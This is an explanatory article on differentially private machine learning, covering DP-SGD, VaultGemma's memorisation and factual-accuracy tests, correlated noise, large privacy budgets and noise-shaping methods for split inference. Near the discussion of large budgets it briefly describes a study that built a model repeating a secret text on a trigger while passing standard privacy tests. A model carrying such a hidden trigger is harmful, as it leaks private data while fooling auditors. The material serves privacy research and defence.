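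In *Less is More*, Ji (2023) presented an earlier mechanism, which used noise of the same shape as product noise, as far more accurate than Gaussian noise. Wei and colleagues found an error in the proof and calculated that, for a list of 128 numbers at ε = 0.1, the true δ was 0.81 instead of the intended 0.00001.

The proof for product noise avoids that error but contains another. It compares only how likely the noise is to have a given length. Noise of a given length spreads over the surface of a sphere, and for a list of M numbers the surface area grows as the length to the power M − 1. The proof leaves this out, which hides most of the leak. At ε = 0.1, a typical draw of product noise protects about as well as Gaussian noise with σ = 4Δ, but the exact condition requires about 31Δ. Putting the prescribed noise level into the limit formula of Wei and colleagues gives a δ of about 0.2. The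 classifier was more accurate because its weights had less protection. The developers also tested an attack that tries to detect whether a record was in the training data, but it did no better than guessing against either kind of noise, so it could not reveal the difference in protection.

For short lists, Wei and colleagues found noise shapes that had up to 15% less squared error at ε = 0.1 than both Gaussian noise and a multidimensional version of Laplace noise. The advantage shrank quickly as the lists grew.

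### Between local and central

Changing whom people have to trust reduces the required noise even more. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and each device flips the answer with probability 5%. Each reply alone has ε = 2.9, which is weak protection. A shuffler, run by a separate party, removes the names and mixes the replies before the server sees them, so the server learns only the number of yeses. Other people's random flips give that number a standard deviation of about 22, while one person's true answer shifts it by 0.9 on average. The total therefore has an ε of about 0.13 at δ = 0.00001.

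The estimated share of yeses is then typically off by about 0.24 percentage points, the same error as if a trusted party had added Gaussian noise to the true count. To reach ε = 0.13 without a shuffler, each device would have to flip 47% of answers, and the estimate would be off by 7.7 points. But if the shuffler passes the names to the server, each person's guarantee returns to ε = 2.9.

Secure summation does the same for long lists. Each device adds a mask to its image, and the masks cancel in the total, so the server sees only the sum. Each device can then add noise with σ = 0.19 instead of 19.4, because the 10,000 draws combine into the noise with σ = 19.4 that the sum needs. The average is as accurate as the trusted party's. Without its mask, one person's image with that little noise would have an ε of about 96, so the protection depends on the masks staying secret.

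The guarantee also depends on the other participants. If half of them give the server their noise draws, the server can subtract those draws and remove half of the noise variance. To keep the guarantee in that case, a designer has to raise every device's σ by 41%.

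## How much accuracy does differentially private training lose?

Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy can reduce accuracy by a few percentage points, while training a language model from scratch reduces it far more. Most of the difference comes from how many records the noise is spread across at each training step. Nearly all of this work uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard form of the gradient perturbation described earlier.

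### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose N people have each contributed one record. In every step the training program does the following:

1. It picks a random batch, including each record with probability B/N, so that the batch holds about B records.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C without changing its direction.
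4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds a Gaussian draw with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.
5. It divides the result by B and uses it to update the model.

Clipping sets the sensitivity, because adding or removing one person's record changes the sum by at most C. In DP-SGD, engineers therefore state the noise level σ as a multiple of C.

Clipping can reduce accuracy even without noise. Suppose three records give gradients of 3, −1 and −1 for some parameter, with an average of +0.33. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the gradients become 1, −1 and −1, and their average is −0.33, so the model moves in the wrong direction. A larger batch with the same mix of records has the same bias.

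A larger batch shrinks the noise in the average gradient. For a model with a million parameters, with clipping norm C = 1 and noise multiplier σ = 1, the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients has a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. Dividing by the batch size B reduces this length to about 1 for a batch of 1,000 records and 0.01 for a batch of 100,000. The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than 1, and is usually much shorter because gradients from different records point in different directions. With the smaller batch, the noise is therefore at least as long as the average gradient.

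The larger batch takes a hundred times as much computation per step. It also affects privacy. Random batches protect people because an attacker doesn't know whether a given record took part in a step, and this protection weakens as the batch takes in a larger share of the records. For a run of T steps, a standard approximation makes the total leakage proportional to

(B/N) × √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

If the program doubles the batch size B, it has to raise σ to keep this number the same. Raising σ from 0.6 to 0.8 is enough in one case, and the noise in the average falls by a third. If σ starts at 3, it has to rise to 5.9, and the noise falls by only 2%. Beyond that point, larger batches waste computation, and reducing the noise further requires more people's data, fewer steps or a larger privacy budget.

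### Smaller models, larger batches

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation among a bigger model, bigger batches and more steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels and without noise, for up to 128,000 steps. They then fitted a formula to these runs that gives a model's prediction error from its size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

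To avoid training with enormous batches, McKenna and colleagues used batches of 1,024 records in every run, then calculated which combinations of batch size, privacy budget and number of people would give the same noise ratio. This assumes that batch size affects the results almost entirely through that ratio, which is reasonable when privacy noise is much larger than the random variation between batches.

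Private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The rule of thumb for ordinary training is 20 training tokens per parameter, but for privacy budgets between 1 and 10, the best number was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Sizing a private model by the ordinary rule would waste most of the computation. In one comparison, a well-chosen configuration matched the best conventional one with a fifth of the computation.

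Extra computation also stops helping at some point, unlike in ordinary language model training. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, the error hardly fell once training used more than 10²⁰ operations. To train a billion-parameter model efficiently, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting text from a billion people and accepting ε of about 10. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested and is based on one text sequence per person.

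### VaultGemma

Google used an updated version of these laws to plan VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the final error was within 1% of the prediction.

Training ran for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and σ = 0.614. With a billion parameters, the noise in each averaged gradient had a length of about 0.04 times C. With a batch of 1,000 sequences and the same σ, the length would have been 19 times C. Because the batches were so large, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, on 2,048 specialised chips. To make such large batches feasible, the team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens, which limits how much text the model can take in at once.

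VaultGemma has a privacy budget of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is a strong guarantee, but it protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. If someone's essay fills five sequences, the budget for the whole essay can be as high as ε = 10. The training mixture also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that protecting each user would be better when it is clear whose data is whose. That is rarely clear for text from the web.

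The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
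| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The scores suggest that this is slightly optimistic. Averaged over the six benchmarks on which all three models were tested, VaultGemma scored 43%, GPT-2 46% and Gemma 3 59%. On ARC-C, which has four-option questions, VaultGemma scored barely above the 25% or so expected from random guessing. But the comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of noise, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

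VaultGemma was still the usual test case for private pre-training more than a year later. Noor, Lyu and Jiang used it as their privately pre-trained model in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026). Google's engineers had meanwhile turned to fine-tuning on companies' private data, which Sinha, McKenna and colleagues discussed in a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

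### Does VaultGemma repeat its training text?

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison sometimes did.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in a 2026 workshop paper, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, that this test missed the passages a model is most likely to memorise. Google drew its passages evenly from the training data, so most of them probably appeared only once. Diwan and colleagues used 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. They kept only passages whose first half has a single continuation in the Pile, and excluded repetitive ones. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7%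 for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

Some of these completions could be correct guesses at predictable text, but in one case the model completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which looks random. The chance of guessing those 80 bits is about one in 10²⁴, so the model must have learned the hash.

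This does not contradict the guarantee, which covers single sequences. For a text that occurs k times, ε becomes kε, and δ grows by a factor of about e^ε with each extra copy. For VaultGemma, δ reaches 1 after about a dozen copies, and the calculation then guarantees no protection. Diwan and colleagues don't know how often their passages occurred in Google's training data, but text that appears five times in the Pile may well appear more often in a larger collection. Sinha and McKenna had also written that the model can generally provide information that appears in many training sequences.

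Copies matter because private information is often repeated too. An email signature appears under every message its owner sends, and a leaked phone number can spread across many websites. Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 prompts such as "You can call Mark at", and found online that two of the replies matched real people's details. They do not present this as evidence of memorisation. They report no such test on an ordinary model, and a common first name makes chance matches more likely.

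### Facts the model fails to learn

The guarantee also keeps a model from learning harmless facts that appear in only a few records. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested whether private models omit such facts or invent something else. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles from the titles, then split the output into single claims and compared these with the real articles.

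On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was finished before anyone had written those articles. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 2 49.4% and GPT-2 27.7%. VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B were trained on the same data mixture, but Gemma 2 2B is twice as large, which accounts for some of the gap. Google warns on VaultGemma's download page that the model "is not a knowledge base".

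The loss was smaller in fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained without added noise, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were new to it. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims on those topics were correct. Fine-tuning without noise raised this to 37.7%. With noise, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Noise therefore lowered accuracy by 3.9 points at ε = 16 and by 6.1 points at ε = 8, and the second loss was larger than the 4.8 points the model had gained from fine-tuning without noise.

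Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and noise flattened these probabilities, giving more weight to wrong words. Five graduate students checked a sample by hand, and their results matched the general trend. In the articles that the automatic check had rated as more accurate, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's.

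In another test, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none even at that rate. The test used only five facts for each number of appearances, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. A large training set would allow much larger batches, so this experiment probably overstates the difficulty for a model like VaultGemma.

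### Noise that partly cancels itself

In DP-SGD, every step adds noise drawn independently of the other steps, and this noise accumulates in the model. After 40 steps with noise level 1, the accumulated noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3. But the trained model depends on the sum of all the updates, so noisier individual updates matter little if their sum is more accurate.

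Suppose that the program adds a new draw at each step and subtracts 80% of the previous one:

noise at step t = z_t − 0.8 z_(t−1)

In the running total, the latest noise draw counts in full, and each earlier one counts for only 20% because the step after it removed the other 80%.

Subtracting 80% of the previous noise draw from each new one weakens privacy unless the draws are larger. Someone who sees all the noisy gradients can add up the latest, 80% of the one before, 64% of the one before that, and so on. All the noise in this sum cancels except the latest draw, z_t. A person's gradient, however, appears in every later sum, with weights 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Together, these contributions have a length of √(1 + 0.64 + 0.41 + …) = 1.67 times the original, so the program has to draw noise with a standard deviation of 1.67 instead of 1 to give the same guarantee.

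The accumulated noise after 40 steps is then 1.67 × √(1 + 39 × 0.04) = 2.7, compared with 6.3 for independent noise, but the noise in a single update is larger, 2.1 instead of 1. If the program subtracted all of the previous draw, the traces would have a length of √40 and the advantage would disappear.

The tutorial *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives a similar example with two parameters, 40 steps and a better pattern of cancellation. The average error in a single gradient rose from 1.10 to 1.70, while the error in the running total fell from 6.02 to 2.34. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) proves that correlated noise improves on independent noise for linear regression. Google has used correlated noise to train models for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

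Storing old draws can take a lot of memory, because each is as large as the set of parameters being trained. In *DP-λCGD*, Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues (2026) avoid this by cancelling only part of the previous draw, which the program recreates from the saved state of its random-number generator. This added less than 2% to the running time on large models. Their method was more accurate than DP-SGD at every privacy budget they tried on CIFAR-10, and at most budgets when fine-tuning two larger models. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) notes that methods that cancel noise over more steps can do better still.

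The gain in accuracy is smaller than you would expect from the drop in accumulated noise. Kalinin and colleagues found that the most accurate models consistently came from cancelling a smaller fraction of the noise than the fraction that minimised the error in the running total. The example above also assumes that each person's record is used only once. When a record is used repeatedly, its traces overlap and add up, so cancelling helps less. If every record is used in every step, the best possible pattern of cancelling reduces the error by only about 6%. Private training favours large batches, which use each record more often, so the gains from larger batches and from cancelling noise partly compete. VaultGemma used independent noise, and whether correlated noise would have helped at that scale is an open question.

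### Is a very weak guarantee worth having?

Another way to regain accuracy is to use a much larger ε. In 2024, Ziller and colleagues trained models on medical images and found that very large values of ε still stopped attackers from reconstructing the images, with little loss of accuracy. McKenna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that values above 1,000 can protect against reconstruction, but they note that ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to learn whether a person's record was in the data.

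Both can be true because a whole image is much harder to guess than a single fact. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, calculated how hard a secret must be to guess for differential privacy to prevent its extraction. Say that a secret has h bits of uncertainty if an attacker's best guess, before seeing the model, is right with probability 2^(−h). With δ = 0, an attacker who gets one guess will succeed with a probability of at most 1% if

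h ≥ 1.44ε + 6.6

At ε = 1,000, the guarantee protects a secret only if the attacker starts with about 1,450 bits of uncertainty about it. A detailed scan may have that much uncertainty even for someone who knows what scans generally look like. A random ten-digit phone number has 33 bits, so the guarantee protects it only up to an ε of about 18. A yes-or-no diagnosis has at most one bit, and at ε = 8 the guarantee would allow an attacker who was 50% sure of the diagnosis to become 99.97% sure.

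Recent tests show that DP-SGD can protect data much better than its formal guarantee implies. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on data containing email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text just before each address or number and asked the model to continue it. The table gives the lowest number of copies at which the attacker recovered at least half of the addresses and numbers.

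| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | never |
| VaultGemma | never | never | never |

With DP-SGD, the attacker recovered no addresses or numbers from any model. Fifty copies at ε = 5 add up to a formal budget of 250, which guarantees almost nothing for a secret of this size. The noise mattered because clipping alone only delayed extraction for two of the models and did not help the third at these thresholds. The accuracy lost to DP-SGD varied from model to model.

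*LLM-CEG* (2026) reports that ε = 8 gave the same measured protection as ε = 0.5 against an attack that tries to detect training records. This is weaker evidence, because an attack that gives the same result at both noise levels may be too weak to detect what leaks at ε = 8. The study also found that private training improved the model, but it measured improvement by how well the model predicted text. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often predict text better while getting more facts wrong.

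The main objection to large budgets is that such tests cover only the attacks someone has tried, and later attacks can be stronger, as they were for text embeddings. Che and colleagues built a model that repeated a secret text word for word when given a trigger, while standard privacy tests found nothing wrong. Their example requires a dishonest trainer, so it is weak evidence about a hospital that trains its own model carefully, but it shows that passing these tests does not prove a model is private. A small ε also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. At ε = 1,000, the guarantee still limits the reconstruction of whole images, but it does not prevent an attacker from inferring a patient's diagnosis.

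Noise can also hurt training even when the privacy budget is large. McKenna and colleagues found that the best way to train a language model at ε = 1,000 was still closer to the best way at ε = 1 than to the best way without noise. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 needed several times as many repetitions at ε = 1,311 as it did without noise (the paper gives both 7 and 30 appearances per pass). An organisation that would otherwise train without noise gains some protection from a large ε, but it has to measure the accuracy loss on its own task, because a result from medical images does not carry over to language models.

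## Can noise be shaped so that the task suffers less?

DP-SGD adds equally strong noise to every entry of a gradient, and most of the other systems described so far do the same to the entries of an input or embedding. A device can often do better if it knows which numbers the task needs. Suppose it sends two features about each person. The first is x = c + d from the running example, which the receiver uses to identify the class. The second, v, is something the person wants to hide, such as their weight relative to the average. It follows a bell curve with variance 1 and is unrelated to the class.

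If the device adds noise with σ = 3 to both features, the receiver classifies 62.4% of people correctly and the attacker's reconstruction error on v is 0.9. If the device sends x without noise and adds noise with σ = 30 to v, accuracy returns to 84.1% and the error on v rises to 0.999. The noise on v does not reduce accuracy because the receiver never uses v, and the device could just as well leave v out. But this leaves d, the person's own deviation, unprotected, so it suits only someone whose secret is v.

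Some noise doesn't affect the task's result, even when the task uses every number. Suppose the receiver needs only the sum of two features, 1.6 and 0.4. The device draws n = 5, adds it to the first, subtracts it from the second, and sends 6.6 and −4.6. The sum is still 2.0, but neither number reveals much about the feature behind it. Shaping noise means finding the directions that don't affect the task and putting most of the noise there.

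### When the secret overlaps with the task

Now suppose the secret is a yes-or-no trait, such as a diagnosis, that matches the class for 90% of people. The device sends only x. An attacker can guess the class the way the receiver does and then guess the matching trait. This works if the class guess is right and the trait matches, or if the class guess is wrong and the trait doesn't match:

0.841 × 0.9 + 0.159 × 0.1 = 77.3%

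Without the release, the attacker would be right half the time. The feature that the task needs also gives away the secret, so hiding the trait requires noise on x itself. If the receiver's accuracy is a and the trait matches the class for a share q of people, the attacker's accuracy is

½ + 2(a − ½)(q − ½)

| Share of people whose trait matches their class | Attacker's accuracy, no noise (receiver 84.1%) | σ = 1 (receiver 76.0%) | σ = 3 (receiver 62.4%) |
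|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 67.1% | 63.0% | 56.2% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 84.1% | 76.0% | 62.4% |

In the last row, the secret is the class itself, so the attacker does exactly as well as the receiver. In the other rows, the attacker's advantage over guessing is a fixed fraction of the receiver's advantage. Shaping the noise can remove leakage beyond that fraction but cannot make the fraction smaller.

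### Learning where the noise can go

In a real embedding, nobody knows in advance which directions the task ignores. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Shredder*, found them by training the noise. Their system is a form of split inference. The training program adds a list of noise values to the embeddings of training examples and lets the server's layers classify the result. It then adjusts the noise values by gradient descent, leaving the model's own parameters alone, to minimise

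classification error − α × (sum of the absolute noise values)

The noise therefore grows where more of it causes few errors, and α sets how strongly the program increases the noise. If the designer knows which attribute to hide, an extra term in the program can favour noise that makes a classifier for that attribute fail. One test was a service that should recognise the gender of a person in a photo but not their identity.

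To avoid reusing one noise draw for everyone, Shredder fits a Laplace distribution to the trained list and keeps only that distribution and the order of the entries from largest to smallest. The program repeats this until it has 20 such patterns. For each input, the device picks a pattern at random, draws fresh numbers from its distribution and arranges them in the saved order. Across six networks for images and text, this cut the estimated mutual information between the input and the transmitted numbers by 74.7% and lowered accuracy by 1.58%.

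Saving the order weakens the protection, because a thousand fresh draws from the same distribution look nearly the same every time once sorted. An attacker who knew the saved patterns could try all 20, subtract the expected values and remove more than 99% of the noise variance. Mireshghallah and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the device's layers and can observe any number of releases. They argue that the noise is hard to predict because the pattern is chosen at random and the values are drawn afresh, but neither would stop an attacker who knew the saved patterns.

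Shredder's patterns are also the same for every input, although the part of a picture that matters can move. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, give the example of a service that detects smiles. It needs the mouth, which is in a different place in each photo, so a fixed pattern has to leave a large area clear. Their device runs a small network that looks at the picture and chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each pixel value x. The device then sends

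w·x + (1 − w)·n

where n comes from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. For x = 0.8 and w = 0.9, this is 0.72 plus weak noise. For w = 0.05, it is 0.04 plus noise almost twenty times as strong as the remaining signal can be. Training adjusts the small network and the server's classifier together, with a penalty on large weights. On face photos, the network kept the area around the mouth, in the green colour channel only, and hid nearly everything else.

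In one test on handwritten digits, the server classified each digit as below 5 or not, while an attacker tried to identify the digit. With the server 98% accurate, the attacker was right 48% of the time, compared with 97.8% under Cloak, an earlier method that uses the same noise levels for every picture. Even 48% is more than the task requires, because an attacker who knew only whether the digit was below 5 would have five candidates left and be right about 20% of the time.

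Noise that depends on the input can itself leak information, because the clear patch shows the attacker where the mouth is. The service provider will probably train the noise network too, since it has the training data. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that users or the open-source community check the network by running attacks on public pictures.

### Dropping information before adding noise

Phones and cameras can often run only the first layer or two of a model. An embedding from so early in the model still contains most of the picture, and hiding it all takes a lot of noise. *InfoDecom*, published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, first removes what the task can do without, so that less noise gives the same calculated protection. It has three steps:

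1. The device splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each colour channel of a block by 64 frequencies, as JPEG compression does. It discards the lowest ones, which carry the broad shapes and colours that people recognise, and in the standard setting keeps 54.
2. Training pulls the embeddings of different pictures closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart, while a second term keeps the classifier accurate.
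3. The device adds Gaussian noise to the embedding. A formula sets σ from the encoder's Jacobian and a target for the leakage measure that Deng and colleagues developed earlier. Lowering the target by 1 multiplies σ by about 2.7.

The ablation tests leave out one step at a time to measure what each contributes. They use CIFAR-10 pictures with brightness scaled from −1 to 1, and an attacker who trains a network to turn embeddings back into pictures.

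| Version | Accuracy | Attacker's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps | 73.3% | 0.0843 |
| Without dropping low frequencies | 62.7% | 0.0849 |
| Without pulling embeddings together | 74.5% | 0.0835 |
| Without noise | 72.7% | 0.0826 |

Dropping the low frequencies improves accuracy by 10.6 percentage points with almost the same measured protection, which supports the main idea. But leaving out the noise lowers the attacker's error by only 2%, so most of the protection in this test doesn't come from the noise. The noise is added to support a calculated minimum for the attacker's error.

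The protection is also only partial. When the device kept just 18 of the 64 frequencies, the attacker's error was 0.249, roughly that of an attacker who learns nothing about the picture, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. At the standard setting, the attacker's error is about a third as large. Keeping 41 frequencies raises it to 0.150 and lowers accuracy by another four points. The tests used an attack designed in 2019 and did not include an image generator that could guess the missing colours and shapes from the edges that remain.

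### Changing the model around the noise

Maeng and colleagues kept the noise equally strong in every entry of the embedding and changed the model instead. They fixed F, the average Fisher information per input entry, and added the noise needed to reach it. Their bound turns F into a minimum error for the attacker. They compared this plain noise with a version that included three changes.

First, they added a similar amount of noise during training, which reduces the mismatch between the model and the data it receives.

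Second, for image models, they put a narrow layer at the end of the device's part of the model and a matching layer on the server that widens the data again. The narrow layer forces the encoder to leave out much of the information in the picture.

Third, they trained the encoder to have a high SNR at the required noise level. With d input entries and J the encoder's Jacobian, reaching a given F takes noise of

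σ = √(sum of the squared entries of J / (d × F))

The encoder needs an output that is large but barely changes when the input changes slightly. An encoder that outputs a number near +1 for almost everyone in one class and near −1 for almost everyone in the other has this property. Making the embedding ten times larger doesn't help, because σ and every entry of J also grow tenfold. The added training term therefore penalises the sum of squares of J relative to the squared length of the embedding.

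The table shows accuracy at two settings. For the single feature in the running example, 1/F = 10 corresponds to σ ≈ 3.2 and a reconstruction error of at least 0.91. Without noise or changes, the image classifier scored 92.7% on CIFAR-10. The text model, DistilBERT, scored 91.0% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, also without noise or changes.

| Model and split | Plain noise, 1/F = 10 | With the changes, 1/F = 10 | Plain noise, 1/F = 100 | With the changes, 1/F = 100 |
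|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, early split | 10.7% | 74.4% | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| Images, middle split | 22.1% | 91.4% | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| Images, late split | 78.5% | 92.4% | 33.5% | 87.6% |
| Text, early split | 50.8% | 82.8% | 49.1% | 81.9% |
| Text, middle split | 76.6% | 83.0% | 61.9% | 82.2% |
| Text, late split | 90.3% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

When the image classifier was split early, plain noise reduced it to chance level, while the changed model classified 74.4% of images correctly. With a late split and 1/F = 10, the changed model scored only 0.3 points below the original. For a film recommendation model at 1/F = 10, the ranking score was 0.746 with plain noise, 0.825 with the changes and 0.823 for the original model.

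In one case, with a late split and 1/F = 10, the changes lowered the text model's accuracy from 90.3% with plain noise to 83.0%. The changed text model scored between 81.9% and 83.0% at every split and noise level, so something other than the amount of noise was probably limiting it. The SNR term may have removed information that the task needed. An engineer should therefore test plain noise too, especially when the required noise is weak.

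The experiment made all the changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Some of the gain over plain noise is the usual benefit of training on noisy data, and the rest comes from an encoder that needs less noise for the same F.

Splitting the model later also helped, because deeper layers retain less information about the input. Mireshghallah and colleagues found the same with Shredder, and *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning* (2023) reports a better balance between accuracy and privacy when the device adds noise in deeper layers, close to the split. However, a later split makes the device run more layers, which reduces the computation saved by splitting.

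### Cleaning up noisy signals during training

Split learning is the training version of split inference. The device sends embeddings of its training records, the server computes the rest of the model, and both sides update their layers. Adding noise to the embeddings makes the trained model much less accurate. Xu, Maity and colleagues (2026) proposed two remedies in *Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals*. Scaling multiplies every number in the noisy embeddings by a constant below 1. Random masking sets a random subset of the numbers to zero. With either remedy, their networks trained under high noise were almost as accurate as networks trained without noise.

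The example commands in Xu and colleagues' code release use σ = 0.7 and either multiply by 0.1 or keep 10% of the numbers. A factor of 0.1 is best when the SNR is 1/9, meaning the noise variance is nine times the signal variance. The table shows the average squared error of the numbers in that case, as a multiple of the signal variance.

| What the server uses | Squared error |
|---|---|
| The noisy numbers | 9.0 |
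| A random 10% of them, the rest set to zero | 1.8 |
| All of them, multiplied by 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Zero for every number | 1.0 |

Scaling cuts the error tenfold, but the result is hardly closer to the true signal than zero would be. The server has applied the shrinking rule from the running example, which an attacker can apply too, and every scaled number still contains a tenth of its noise draw. Multiplying by a constant does not change the information in the numbers, since anyone can divide by it.

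Accuracy can still recover for two reasons. An embedding describes the class with many numbers, so the server can combine weak evidence from all of them, as in the example with 25 features. Scaling also reduces the large, erratic training updates that large random values cause. The accuracy lost without scaling was then mostly a training problem, and the noisy embedding still contained the information needed to identify the class.

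Xu and colleagues also report that their networks resisted a leading reconstruction attack better than networks with plain noise. Scaling on the server can't be the direct cause, because an attacking server also has the unscaled numbers. The scaling may have changed what the device's layers learned to send. Sending the same picture repeatedly is a further risk in split learning. The example program for CIFAR-10 goes through the data 200 times. If the device's layers barely changed and the device drew fresh noise each time, averaging 200 embeddings of one picture would cut σ from 0.7 to about 0.05.

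### Noise only where the output varies

PAC (probably approximately correct) Privacy fits the noise to how much a result depends on the secret. Differential privacy needs the sensitivity, which nobody can calculate closely for most training programs. PAC Privacy uses simulation instead. The designer chooses a distribution of possible datasets, runs the program on many datasets drawn from it and measures how much the output varies.

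If an output number has variance V across the possible datasets, adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² limits the mutual information between the dataset and the noisy output to V/(2σ²) nats. A number that is the same for every dataset needs no noise. For several numbers, the limits add, and the total noise variance for a given overall limit is smallest when each number's noise variance is proportional to its standard deviation across datasets.

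Suppose two outputs have standard deviations of 4 and 1, and the limit is 0.5 nats. Equal noise would need a variance of 17 on each output, 34 in total. Shaped noise would need a variance of 20 on the first and 5 on the second, 25 in total. If the second output never varied, it would need no noise, and the first would need a noise variance of 16.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, applied this to a language model that writes text after fine-tuning on private documents. They made 128 overlapping selections of the private records, which they call worlds, with each record in exactly 64 of them. They trained a small add-on to a public model, GPT-2-small, for each world. The secret is which world is the real one. The program then chooses each token as follows:

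1. The public model picks a set of candidate tokens.
2. Each world votes for one candidate. All worlds use the same random numbers to make their choice, so that worlds with similar opinions usually vote alike.
3. The program measures how much the votes disagree. It gives more weight to worlds that fit the noisy votes from earlier steps, which the program keeps to itself.
4. It adds noise to the real world's vote, in proportion to the disagreement, and publishes the winning token.

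If all worlds vote for the same token, that token reveals nothing about which world is real, and the program adds no noise. This was the case for most tokens. When the worlds disagreed, the noise changed the token 26% of the time at the loosest privacy setting and 52% at the strictest.

The proof limits the total information that the tokens reveal about the real world to b × T, where b is the limit per token and T is the number of tokens. At the strictest setting, b is 2⁻³² nats, so a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 nats. Because each record is in half the worlds, an attacker starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether the real world contains it. A standard inequality limits the improvement to √(0.00023/2), or 1.08 percentage points, so the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most 51.08%.

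At this setting the model kept 74% of the improvement that fine-tuning gives without privacy. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared the new method with PMixED, a differentially private method that moves each prediction towards a public model's. At the same limit on the attacker's success, the new method kept 98% of its noise-free gain at every length from 100 to a million tokens. PMixED kept at most 56% of its own noise-free gain, and between 1% and 3% at a million tokens, because it has to divide a fixed privacy budget among all the tokens.

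PMixED's guarantee is stronger than PAC Privacy's because it holds for every possible dataset, while PAC Privacy's holds on average over the distribution that the designer chose. The test also used one small model and one collection of Wikipedia text. A real service would have to run 128 versions of the model's add-on for every token.

The guarantee hides which records the real world used but does not restrict what the text contains, so it may not stop the model from repeating memorised text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made the model memorise a test phrase and found a setting at which an attacker could not tell whether the real world contained it, but the model still produced the phrase just as often. If worlds are random halves of the records, a phone number that appears in seven records would be missing from only about one world in 128. Nearly all worlds could then vote for it, and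 the program would publish it with little or no noise.

### Which of these methods have a proof?

The main objection to shaped noise is that most designers test it only against attacks they already know. Shaped noise is also risky because the designer adds little noise in some directions and assumes they contain no private information.

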